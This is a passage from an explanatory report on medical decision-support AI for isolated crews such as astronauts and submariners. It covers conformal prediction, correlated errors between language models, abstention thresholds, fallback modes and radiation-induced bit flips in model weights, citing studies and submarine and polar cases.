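In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many confident errors in models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small enough to carry. When one of these models answered biomedical questions, filters based on entropy alone had to withhold nearly every answer to bring the error rate down to 15%. Adding a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right, gave better results. The probe needs access to that activity, which a crew running an open model on its own computer would have. However, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably make the error rate easier to control on medical exam questions, the hardest of the study's three question sets.

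### A list of diagnoses with a guarantee

Software that uses conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of one diagnosis and a confidence score. The list should contain the true diagnosis with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to build such a list from any model, even a poor one.

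The developers need a calibration set, a group of patients whose true diagnoses they know and whom the model has not seen in training. With 99 such patients and a target of 90%, the method works like this:

1. For each patient, take the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. The result is the patient's score, and a high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
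3. Multiply the number of patients plus one by the target, which gives 100 × 0.90 = 90. The 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a crew member with pain in the side, the model might give 55% to a kidney stone, 25% to a strained muscle, 17% to a kidney infection and 3% to appendicitis. The list would contain the first three. The crew can take a longer list as a sign that the case is less certain.

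The guarantee requires the new patient to come from the same population as the other 99. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The true diagnosis is on the list whenever that place is among the first 90, which happens 90 times in 100. (Angelopoulos and Bates's general formula puts the probability between 90% and 91%.) The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

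The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With only 99 patients, the rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

The crew also can't rely on the list alone to decide what to treat, because even when the guarantee holds, the true diagnosis is missing for about one patient in ten. Under the harms and benefits assumed earlier, the crew should use the needle whenever the probability of trapped air in the chest is above 10%, but a list that leaves out everything below 15% would omit it at 12%.

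### Where the guarantee fails

The counting argument fails if new patients differ from the calibration patients. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five programs to detect chronic kidney disease, using records from a hospital in India, and set their lists to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The lists contained it 80 to 98% of the time for other patients from the same records, but only 21 to 25% of the time for 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

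The Boston test was harsh. Kidney disease was much rarer there (24% of patients, compared with 62.5%), and 7 of the 24 measurements that the programs used were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian records. The study shows how badly the method can fail, but not how often it will. A ship could easily face the same two problems, because its crew would be healthier than hospital patients and it would lack many of a hospital's tests.

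The programs also gave no warning. One of them, a logistic regression, gave the same answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. Exactly that share had kidney disease, so the program appears to have classified every patient as having it.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, separated the possible causes. They trained a model to find tumours in tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others, where the lists fell short of their target. The lists also fell short on slides from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion of slides with tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but a crew of six will never produce that many cases of any condition.

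Knowing how different new patients are from the calibration patients may not show how far coverage will fall. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses supply-chain data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that the same disruption reduced coverage by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected distribution shift on all eight tasks but did not predict which would fail badly. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy that gives more weight to calibration questions resembling the new one. It improved coverage on general exam questions when the subject changed, but weighting can't help much if no calibration patient resembles someone who has spent a year in weightlessness.

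Even when patients match the calibration set, the guarantee applies to all of them together, not to each disease separately. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have minor illnesses and 50 have a dangerous one. If the list contains the true diagnosis for 93% of the first group and 33% of the second, it does so for about 900 patients overall, and the 90% guarantee holds. Yet the list would omit the dangerous illness for two thirds of the patients who have it.

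Mehrtens and colleagues saw this pattern with seven skin conditions. The lists met the overall target, but they included ordinary moles more often than required and every other condition less often, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Developers can calibrate the lists separately for each disease, but at 99 patients for each of the 100 conditions on Garcia-Gomez's list, they would need 9,900 patients with known diagnoses. Patients with rare conditions would be the hardest to find.

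The method is least useful for a question with two possible answers, such as whether a growth is cancerous. A program could meet the 90% guarantee by listing both answers for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong answer for the other 10%, in which case every definite answer it gave would be wrong.

### A second model

A crew could also have a second model review the first one's diagnosis. How much this adds depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If each misses a share $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

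$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the probability that both checkers miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second checker therefore cuts misses by 45%, compared with 90% if the two checkers' errors were independent.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on general subjects. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

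Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It isn't a correlation, so it can't replace the 0.5 in the formula, but it matters if the crew relies on disagreement between the models to detect errors. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 10% of patients and are both wrong for 5.5%. If they agree in 60% of those shared errors, 3.3% of patients get the same wrong diagnosis from both models, and the crew gets no warning. If the models erred independently and chose wrong answers at random, the figure would be about 0.3%.

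Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design, so a crew should choose models that differ in both. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. The two best models available may therefore make a worse pair than one good model and a slightly weaker one that makes different errors.

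The same study also used some models to grade others. Each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. A medical reviewer could approve a wrong diagnosis for the same reason.

Rewording the question for the reviewer may not help much. In one analysis, *MedHallu* (2025) had a model write 50 false answers to each medical question and grouped them by meaning. The answers in a group tended to either all fool the reviewing model or all fail to. Those that fooled it were closer in meaning to the correct answer. This suggests a reviewer will catch an absurd diagnosis more easily than a plausible one, such as a strained muscle in a patient with a kidney stone.

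Two models also share errors when they work from the same findings, as the Navy's program shared the corpsmen's errors. A second model should therefore get the original measurements and images, not the first model's summary, and give its own diagnosis before it sees the first model's. It still could not account for a symptom that nobody had recorded.

### Rules, sensors and repeat measurements

As a second check, a crude method can help more than a sophisticated one if it fails for different reasons than the first checker. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and a set of fixed rules independently misses half, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, slightly less than the 5.5% for two good checkers with correlated misses.

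Rules suit drug safety because many dangerous prescriptions break a limit that pharmacists can write down in advance. A program can refuse a dose above the maximum for the patient's weight, a drug the patient is allergic to, or two drugs that are dangerous together. For example, an 80-kilogram crew member taking enoxaparin at 1.5 milligrams per kilogram should get 120 milligrams a day. If a language model misplaces the decimal point and recommends 1,200 milligrams, one line of ordinary code can block the dose. The code applies each rule the same way every time, and engineers can test every rule before launch.

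*WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 language models on women's health, shows why developers shouldn't leave this job to the model. The models recognised urgent cases 89 to 100% of the time, but their awareness of contraindications, the reasons a particular patient should not have a treatment, ranged from 18% to 94%. A model that recognises an emergency may still recommend a treatment that is unsafe for that patient.

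Rules can't detect a wrong diagnosis. A safe dose of an antibiotic passes every rule even if the patient has a blood clot. Strict limits can also block good care, because the right treatment in an emergency sometimes breaks a rule that makes sense in routine care. And if the rules produce too many false alarms, the crew will start to dismiss the alarms.

Measurements need their own checks because every model depends on them. Some can be checked against each other. A finger sensor and an electrocardiogram both give a heart rate, so if the electrocardiogram goes flat while the finger sensor still shows a strong pulse, a loose electrode is much more likely than a cardiac arrest. When there are only two sensors and they disagree, the software can detect an error but can't identify which sensor is wrong. Adding a third sensor can identify the faulty one, unless two of the three share a fault.

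Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not consistent bias. If single blood pressure readings typically vary by 8 points around the true value, the average of four varies by only 4, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But a cuff that is too small for the arm reads high every time, so averaging more readings doesn't correct the error.

The most useful way to recheck a result is often with a different test. Suppose a crew member feels well, but a blood test shows potassium high enough to stop the heart. Blood cells that burst in the sample can release enough potassium to cause this result. If the crew member's actual level is normal, treatment would push it dangerously low. Testing a fresh sample would reveal the mistake. An electrocardiogram helps show whether there is time to take one, although a normal trace doesn't completely rule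 out high potassium.

A single fault can still defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If someone enters an 80-kilogram astronaut's weight as 180, the model calculates too large a dose, and neither the second model nor the rule flags it, because all three use the same record. To catch the error, the rule would need a separate source for the weight, such as the last several entries, which would show an implausible gain of 100 kilograms in a month.

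### Did the treatment work?

The patient's response to treatment is evidence that doesn't depend on any model. If the diagnosis is right and the treatment suits it, the patient should usually improve in a particular way and time. For this to work as a check, the software has to record its prediction before treatment starts. Otherwise it is easy to see any small change afterwards as progress.

Suppose a crew member has a fever, a cough and chest pain. The software puts the probability of pneumonia at 80% and that of a blood clot in the lung at 20%. The crew starts an antibiotic and records that the fever should be gone and breathing easier within three days. If the patient has pneumonia, there is a 90% chance of this happening. If they have a clot, there is a 30% chance that they will seem better anyway. (All these figures are invented.)

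After three days, the patient is no better. The probability of pneumonia is now

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.08}{0.22} \approx 36\%$$

A clot is now the more likely diagnosis at 64%, so the software should reopen the case and start from the original findings, not from the assumption of pneumonia. As with the Navy's program, the true diagnosis may also never have been on the list.

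Treatment can fail even when the diagnosis is right. The bacteria may resist the antibiotic, or the drug may have lost its strength in storage, a known concern on long missions. If there is a 10% chance that the drug is useless, and patients with untreated pneumonia fail to improve 70% of the time, the chance that a treated patient with pneumonia fails to improve rises from 10% to 16%. A failed treatment then lowers the probability of pneumonia only to 48%. Before changing the diagnosis, the crew should check the drug's age and whether the patient took it.

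Recovery is harder to interpret because many people get better without the right treatment. If the patient with suspected pneumonia had improved, the probability of pneumonia would have risen from 80% to 92%. Suppose a different crew member has a blocked, painful nose. The software again estimates an 80% probability of a bacterial infection that needs an antibiotic, but the alternative is a virus from which 85% of patients recover within the same time anyway.

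| Alternative diagnosis | Chance of improving anyway | Original diagnosis if the patient improves | Original diagnosis if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Virus | 85% | 81% | 73% |

In the second case, recovery raises the probability of a bacterial infection by only one percentage point. If the software treated every recovery as proof of a bacterial infection, it would count this case as a success. After it had treated 100 patients with viruses this way, its records would show an 85% cure rate for the antibiotic, even though the drug had no effect.

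Mike Fincke's loss of speech on the space station lasted about 20 minutes. Any drug his crewmates had given him after 15 minutes would have seemed to work almost at once, even if it had done nothing. The astronaut with the neck clot had no sign of it ten days after landing, which fits successful treatment. But if the earlier images had shown only disturbed blood flow, the return to gravity might also explain the apparent recovery.

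Some treatments also hide an illness without curing it. A strong painkiller can make a patient with appendicitis feel better while the appendix gets worse. The prediction should therefore include something the treatment doesn't directly change, such as a blood test or a scan. When the patient's condition allows, the crew should also start treatments one at a time, since otherwise they couldn't tell which one had helped.

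Timing also limits this check. An antibiotic may need two or three days to show an effect, so a crew that checks after six hours could abandon the right treatment. But if the patient has a large clot instead, waiting three days could kill them. The software would need to sound an alarm if the patient deteriorates sharply before then, such as through a fall in blood oxygen, and immediately reassess the dangerous alternatives. The check works best for treatments that act quickly. When a needle releases trapped air from the chest, breathing and blood pressure should improve within minutes, and if they don't, the crew knows to look for another cause.

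In permanent isolation, outcomes like these would be the only new evidence about whether the software was still well calibrated. A settlement of 1,000 people would need 99 years to collect 99 calibration patients for a disease that affects one person in 1,000 each year. Those patients' recorded diagnoses would also have come from the software. If it had mistaken harmless viruses for bacterial infections all along, the patients would have recovered anyway, and the records would make its diagnoses look correct.

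## What should happen when the system is unsure or fails?

When a hospital's diagnostic program isn't confident enough to answer, it can abstain and leave the patient to a doctor. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists the usual next steps as a human expert, a more powerful model or more data. A crew that can't reach a doctor may be able to collect more data, but it has no expert and is probably already running the best model on board. If the program abstains, the patient gets the crew's default care, which may be antibiotics from a standing protocol or only rest and fluids. Abstaining therefore amounts to choosing that care, which can be the wrong treatment for the patient.

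### When is it worth abstaining?

The standard rule for abstention comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let $p$ be the probability that the program's best answer is right, $E$ the cost of a wrong answer and $A$ the cost of abstaining. If a right answer costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times E$. The program should answer when this is less than $A$, which means when

$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{E}$$

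In a hospital, $A$ is mainly the cost of a doctor's time. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that $A$ may vary in reality but that researchers typically treat it as constant. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which $A$ depends on the case. A crew without a doctor needs that version, because $A$ becomes the harm the patient suffers under default care, which varies from case to case.

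Suppose a crew member has an infection and the software has to choose one of several antibiotics. Giving the wrong one costs 10 units, because the infection continues and the drug may have side effects. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Situation | Cost of abstaining | Answer if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, where a doctor takes over | 1 | 90% |
| Ship, mild infection that usually clears by itself | 0.5 | 95% |
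| Ship, infection that worsens slowly | 4 | 60% |
| Ship, infection that is spreading fast | 8 | 20% |

In a hospital, software that is 70% sure of its choice should hand the patient over to a clinician. On the ship, it should recommend the antibiotic for either of the two worsening infections but still abstain for the mild one. Using the hospital's 90% threshold on the ship would leave some seriously ill patients without a drug that would probably have helped them.

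Better default care also raises the threshold. If the crew had a protocol for fast-spreading infections that reduced the harm of abstaining from 8 units to 2, the threshold would rise from 20% to 80%. The software could then be much more cautious even if nobody had improved it.

The rule assumes that the program's probabilities are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using it when the probabilities are only a model's estimates from data, and they prefer thresholds based on the model's error rates in tests. Errors in the probabilities matter most when the threshold is low. A crew that acts at a stated confidence of 25% is making a reasonable decision if the true figure is 25%, but a poor one if it is 10%.

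The crew's response should also depend on why the program abstained. If a patient's findings fit two illnesses about equally well, the crew may be able to run another test or choose a treatment that works for both. If the findings are unlike anything in the training data, the program's probabilities mean little. The cause might be an illness the developers left out or, as Hendrickx and colleagues mention, a broken sensor. The crew should then check the equipment and treat the problems it can measure, such as low blood oxygen.

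### Who receives the case?

A system's decision to hand over a case should also depend on the skill of the person who receives it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. Handing these cases to a doctor makes sense only if the doctor is better at detecting it. Madras and colleagues call their method learning to defer. They show that the older approach, which uses a fixed penalty for abstaining, is the special case in which the next decision-maker does equally well on every patient.

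On a ship, the next decision-maker may be a medical officer with 40 hours of training, so the software should abstain less often than it would if a specialist were available. Newer methods allow for experts who are only sometimes available. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a program can use its own prediction or pay a fee to consult any available expert. If nobody is available, it has to use its own prediction. A medical system should also be able to choose default care.

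Abstaining can also affect the people who have to decide instead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 259 hospital clinicians were asked to treat written cases of patients with shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions. For others, the AI withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table shows the results for the conditions the AI got wrong or withheld.

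| | No AI | Prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained instead of giving a wrong prediction, it prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused. But clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when the AI abstained as when it gave a wrong prediction. They had all confirmed beforehand that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference reliably.

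These were survey cases, and the clinicians might have been more careful with real patients. Still, a blank space or a polite refusal seems risky for a crew with less training. It might be safer to tell the crew that the software has no diagnosis, that they should start the fever protocol, and that someone should measure blood pressure again in an hour. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a message would prevent missed treatments.

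Tests of AI systems differ in how they score abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores a program as correct if it either asks for missing information or states that it can't proceed. Asking is useful on a ship, because someone on board may know the answer. A program that only states that it can't proceed would get the same credit but leave the patient with default care. *READY or Not* (2026) suits medicine better because it measures how reliable the whole process is after a case has gone to a human reviewer.

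### Stepping down in stages

The software may also stop working altogether, so a crew needs fallbacks, which are simpler modes of care that planners set in advance. The sequence below is a proposal, but crews already use several of its steps.

| Mode | When to use it | What the crew loses | When to go back up | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Normally | Nothing | Not applicable | In development |
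| Smaller model on separate hardware | The main computer fails or power is short | Some accuracy, perhaps image reading | The main system passes a set of stored test cases | Proposal |
| Fixed protocols | Both models fail, or confidence is below the threshold | Advice fitted to the patient | A model passes its tests, or new findings raise confidence | Established on submarines |
| Paper checklist | No computer works | Automatic dose checks, alarms and records | A computer works and the crew has entered everything it did meanwhile | Established |
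| Supportive care (oxygen, fluids, pain relief, close watching) | No protocol fits, or the right drug has run out | Treatment of the cause | The diagnosis becomes clear or a protocol fits | Established |

The smaller model helps when the main computer breaks down. It is much less useful when the full model is working but gives an uncertain answer about a patient, because a smaller model usually contains less knowledge. In that case the crew should go straight to a fixed protocol. The smaller model also needs its own computer and power supply, or one fault could stop both models.

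Garcia-Gomez notes that astronauts already have an onboard checklist for routine and emergency medical procedures. A paper checklist will still work after a power cut, but the crew has to keep careful notes while using it. If the medical officer gives a painkiller during an outage and nobody enters the dose afterwards, the software could recommend the same dose again when it restarts.

### Switching to a simpler controller

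Engineers who want to use a complex controller that they can't fully verify often pair it with a simple one that they can. In this arrangement, called the Simplex design, a monitor checks the state of the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can do something dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the design in a 2001 paper, and Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, and doesn't have to do everything the complex one does.

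The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose simple controller does nothing but brake. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. A rover travelling at 2 metres per second that can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres. If the monitor checks every half second, the rover could cover another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres there would still be room to stop, but waiting for another check could cause a crash.

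In the traditional design, the simple controller then stays in charge permanently. Phan and colleagues let the complex controller regain control. The monitor simulates what the complex controller would do next, and returns control only if the simulation shows no need to switch again within a set time. This also stops the machine from flipping back and forth between controllers. Phan and colleagues used this rule for an artificial pancreas run by a neural network, a program that learns from examples.

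As a simple fallback, an insulin pump can return to a preset rate when its glucose sensor fails. It keeps delivering insulin because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without it. But the preset rate can be unsafe if the wearer's glucose was already low when the sensor failed, because more insulin could lower it further. The wearer therefore needs to check their glucose with a drop of blood.

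Spacecraft have a safe mode for serious faults, in which they typically shut down everything they don't need, turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions from Earth. NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Signals took about nine hours to travel to Earth and back, but engineers had the craft doing scientific work again by 7 July. The mission lost some observations during the wait, but the craft was not harmed.

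### Why a patient can't be parked

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the simple controller's typical job as carrying out simple halt procedures or other safe operations using well-understood control methods. Stopping can keep a rover safe on level ground, but a patient with internal bleeding will be worse off in an hour even if every machine in the room has stopped correctly.

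Supportive care can slow this decline. Schlotman and colleagues use compensatory reserve to measure how close someone is to collapse. Suppose a bleeding patient has 60% of their reserve left and loses 10 percentage points an hour. They have six hours, or 12 if fluids halve the rate. That gives the crew six more hours to find and stop the bleeding, but the patient will still collapse if the crew doesn't stop it. Each medical fallback should therefore have a time limit and a next step. The limit should be well short of the estimate, in case the patient suddenly gets worse.

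Engineers can also calculate a rover's stopping distance and test its brakes as often as they like, but nobody can prove that a treatment protocol will keep every patient safe. Doctors can at best measure how often it fails, and some of the few figures from places without a surgeon come from submarines.

### Appendicitis on a submarine

Surgeons usually treat appendicitis by removing the appendix, because an infected one can burst. A US submarine has nobody who can do this safely. Its corpsman has a year of medical training and prescribes drugs under standing orders, instructions that a doctor has approved in advance. Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero (2026) report in *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* that corpsmen learn to treat appendicitis with antibiotics, and that this works in up to 85% of cases. Hornez, Gellie and colleagues (2009) described the US protocol in *Appendicite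 aiguë et médecins des sous-marins* as bed rest, a tube through the nose into the stomach, intravenous fluids, and the antibiotics gentamicin and cefoxitin.

On 100 British submarine patrols, 20 people had symptoms of appendicitis. All were treated without surgery, and only one got so much worse that he had to be evacuated. *The medical management of acute appendicitis in a nonsurgical environment* (1990) reviews nine other cases treated with antibiotics. All nine patients responded well, although some later had the same symptoms again.

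These results may make the protocol look more effective than it is. In Hornez and colleagues' figures, British crews recorded appendicitis about three times as often per day at sea as French crews. Some of the British patients may have had a milder illness that would have passed without antibiotics.

On the French navy's missile submarines, by contrast, the doctor operates on appendicitis immediately. The submarines carry a nurse trained in anaesthesia and an operating room, and getting a patient to a hospital takes two to three days at best. Hornez and colleagues considered a failure rate of 15 to 20% for antibiotics unacceptable, since a patient whose treatment failed could develop a severe infection far from help. When they wrote, French doctors had removed 34 appendixes at sea, and three of those patients, including a submarine's doctor, had still needed evacuation.

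Each policy makes sense for the people on board. An early operation is probably safer than antibiotics if a trained doctor performs it, and much more dangerous if a corpsman has to improvise. A ship's fallback plan should therefore depend on who is available, and it should cover the case where the doctor is the patient. The plan should also depend on the diagnosis. Antibiotics cure about 93% of hospital patients with an abscess around the appendix, and the French now recommend trying them first for this condition, provided that the doctor has confirmed the abscess with a scan and can drain it through the skin if the antibiotics fail.

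The protocol is also more likely to fail on a longer mission. A submarine patrol lasts about 70 days, so a patient whose appendicitis comes back will often be ashore by then. Prucka and colleagues cite failure rates of about 30% within a year and up to 40% after five years. *Gut check* reports similar results to the lower figure from two trials on land, in which 71% and 73% of the patients who received antibiotics avoided an operation. On a Mars mission of almost three years, the protocol could therefore fail about twice as often as the 15% that submariners expect, and the crew could not take the patient to a hospital.

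A crew would need to notice a failure early. *Non-operative Management of Uncomplicated Appendicitis* lists warning signs including fever, blood tests showing strong inflammation, a widened appendix and a hard deposit inside it. A Mars protocol could use these as triggers for the next step, which might be to drain an abscess through the skin. Prucka and colleagues say this technique has been shown to be practical in weightlessness.

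Submarine crews have managed illness in general well with limited means. The same 100 British patrols had 106 medical emergencies that might have put a patient in hospital on land. Only the one appendicitis patient left the submarine early, and 12 patients went to hospital after the patrol. These results are encouraging for fixed protocols, but submariners are mostly young and healthy, and some of the emergencies would have resolved with any care. Captains also avoid evacuations because surfacing gives away the submarine's position, so the low number of evacuations partly reflects reluctance to request them.

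### Soldiers and polar crews

Military medics use the term prolonged field care for looking after a casualty longer than planned because evacuation is late. Schlotman and colleagues call it a top priority for the US Army, which could once count on flying most casualties to a surgical team quickly. US military guidance for prolonged field care sorts many tasks into minimum, better and best versions. For example, a medic with almost no equipment can monitor a patient by writing down pulse and blood pressure at regular intervals, while one with more equipment can use a continuous monitor.

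This is an established form of graded fallback, and an AI system for a ship could copy it. A protocol that specifies only the best treatment is no use once the equipment it requires breaks. Evidence that the guidance saves lives is hard to get because nobody can run a controlled trial on casualties whose evacuation is delayed. Much of the guidance rests on hospital experience and individual case reports.

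Polar expeditions also prepare for illness when evacuation is impossible. Australia's Antarctic programme trains members of the wintering crew to assist the station's doctor in an operation, and it requires the doctor to have their appendix removed before leaving. In April 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the only doctor at a Soviet station in Antarctica, developed appendicitis. He first tried antibiotics and rest. When he got worse and the weather ruled out a flight, he removed his own appendix under local anaesthetic while colleagues held a mirror and passed him instruments. He was back at work in about two weeks.

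Rogozov survived because he had the skill to operate when the antibiotics failed. If no one in the crew had been a surgeon, the last option would have been supportive care. One success is also weak evidence of how often such an operation would work, because cases that end badly are less likely to become famous.

### Losing contact during treatment

A crew may start a treatment with help from Earth and then lose the link. Operators of uncrewed aircraft plan for a similar problem by programming a route for the aircraft to follow if it loses its radio signal. Doctors could likewise state in each order how long it remains valid and what the crew should do once it expires.

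Gentamicin, one of the drugs in the US Navy's appendicitis protocol, can damage the kidneys and hearing, so doctors often monitor its level in the blood. If a crew relied on Earth to interpret the results and lost contact on the third day, it would have no way to adjust the dose. A complete order would include, from the start, the number of days to continue the drug, the signs that mean the crew should stop, and the antibiotic to use instead. Such orders are a proposal for Mars, but they resemble the standing orders that corpsmen already follow. When a loss of contact is predictable, such as the two weeks when Mars is behind the Sun, the crew could also postpone any treatment that needs frequent advice, as long as the patient can wait.

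### Failure during a procedure

A failure mid-procedure leaves less time to think. Suppose the software is guiding a medical officer through inserting a chest drain and the screen goes dark after the first cut. An open chest wound could let air in and collapse the lung, so the officer can't stop and wait for the computer to restart.

Spacecraft engineers face this problem when a craft has to brake into orbit. If it shut down its engine halfway and went into safe mode, it would fly past the planet, so engineers usually program it to work through faults until the engine burn is complete. Medical planners could similarly mark the points in each procedure where a caregiver can safely stop and the stretches they have to finish once they start. Before starting one of those stretches, the caregiver would need the remaining steps on paper and all the instruments within reach. If they couldn't finish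 without the software, they shouldn't begin unless the patient would probably die otherwise.

Machines already treating the patient need different responses to a fault, depending on the treatment. A sedation pump should stop, and someone has to watch the patient's breathing. A pump giving a drug to maintain blood pressure should usually keep its last rate and sound an alarm, because the patient's pressure could collapse within minutes if the pump stopped. If a ventilator fails, someone has to squeeze a breathing bag. That would occupy one member of a six-person crew, or more if they took turns, until they repaired the machine.

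Once the software is working again, the crew shouldn't immediately trust it with the patient. Phan and colleagues keep the simple controller in charge while the complex one runs in "shadow mode", proposing actions without carrying them out. A medical system could do the same for a few hours while the crew compares its advice with the protocol and with what happens to the patient. That would be long enough to reveal a gross fault, such as a corrupted drug table, but not a rare one.

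All these plans assume that someone will eventually repair the system. New Horizons could wait in safe mode because engineers on Earth could find the fault and send new commands. People at the nearest star or in permanent isolation would have to repair the software themselves or continue without it, using protocols and paper. Any protocol that ends with sending the patient to a hospital would need a different last step.

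## How does the system stay reliable over years without outside support?

A medical computer can become less reliable over a long mission without breaking down. Radiation can change the numbers inside its model. Its medical knowledge goes out of date, and the crew's bodies, drugs and instruments stop matching the ones its developers planned for. If it keeps learning on board, it may also learn its own mistakes as if they were correct. Engineers have tested the effects of radiation in laboratories and in orbit. Nobody has run a medical AI for years without outside support, so most of what follows about ageing knowledge, changing bodies and learning on board is reasoning rather than test results.

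### What a charged particle does to a model

A computer stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical state. A fast charged particle that passes through a chip leaves a trail of loose charge, which can flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a soft error because the chip is undamaged and rewriting the bit corrects the error.

The harm depends on which bit flips. A common format stores a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and 23 for the digits. If the number is 0.2, flipping the last digit changes it by about 0.000000015. Flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies it by $2^{128}$:

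$$0.2 \times 2^{128} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{37}$$

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, saw this happen when they flipped bits in the calculations of six small language models. The huge number spread through later steps and changed the output. On average, one random flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. This is close to the 86% expected if each flip acted independently ($1 - 0.783^8$). Crashes became the main problem as the number of flips grew. Silent changes are more worrying because a crew would notice a crash. However, Chai and colleagues counted any change of wording as an error, even if the meaning stayed the same.

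Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how a single flip affected the accuracy of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions. Averaged over the models, a flip lowered accuracy by up to about five percentage points, depending on the task. On one programming test, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% when the flip hit a temporary calculation and to 38.2% when it hit a stored weight, one of the model's parameters. A damaged weight does more harm because it affects every later word. On a ship, it would also affect every later patient until someone reloaded the model. Asking the same question 15 times might not reveal the problem, since all 15 answers would come from the same damaged weights.

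A model makes different kinds of mistakes as damage to it builds up. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped a growing share of the bits in models that were solving mathematics and programming problems. With few flips, the wrong answers were mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning. With more, some models mixed languages or stopped halfway, and with many they produced meaningless strings. Mild damage is therefore more dangerous to a crew, who might act on a fluent wrong answer but would not act on meaningless text.

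Garcia and colleagues chose a 24-billion-parameter model for NASA's assistant. At an error rate of one flipped bit in a trillion, that model would usually have one flip or none, and at one in a billion it would have about 384. In the programming tests, most failed answers were still fluent at one in a billion, but at higher rates all failed answers were gibberish.

None of these experiments used medical questions, and all of them flipped bits at random. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a large simulation of faults in a graphics processor, found that real silent errors follow patterns and are not independent. Tests that use random flips may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a fault does harm.

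### Radiation tests and the space station's computers

Language models already run in orbit. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) mentions a satellite that has run Google's Gemma on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, and notes that the European handbook on machine learning in space does not yet cover large language models.

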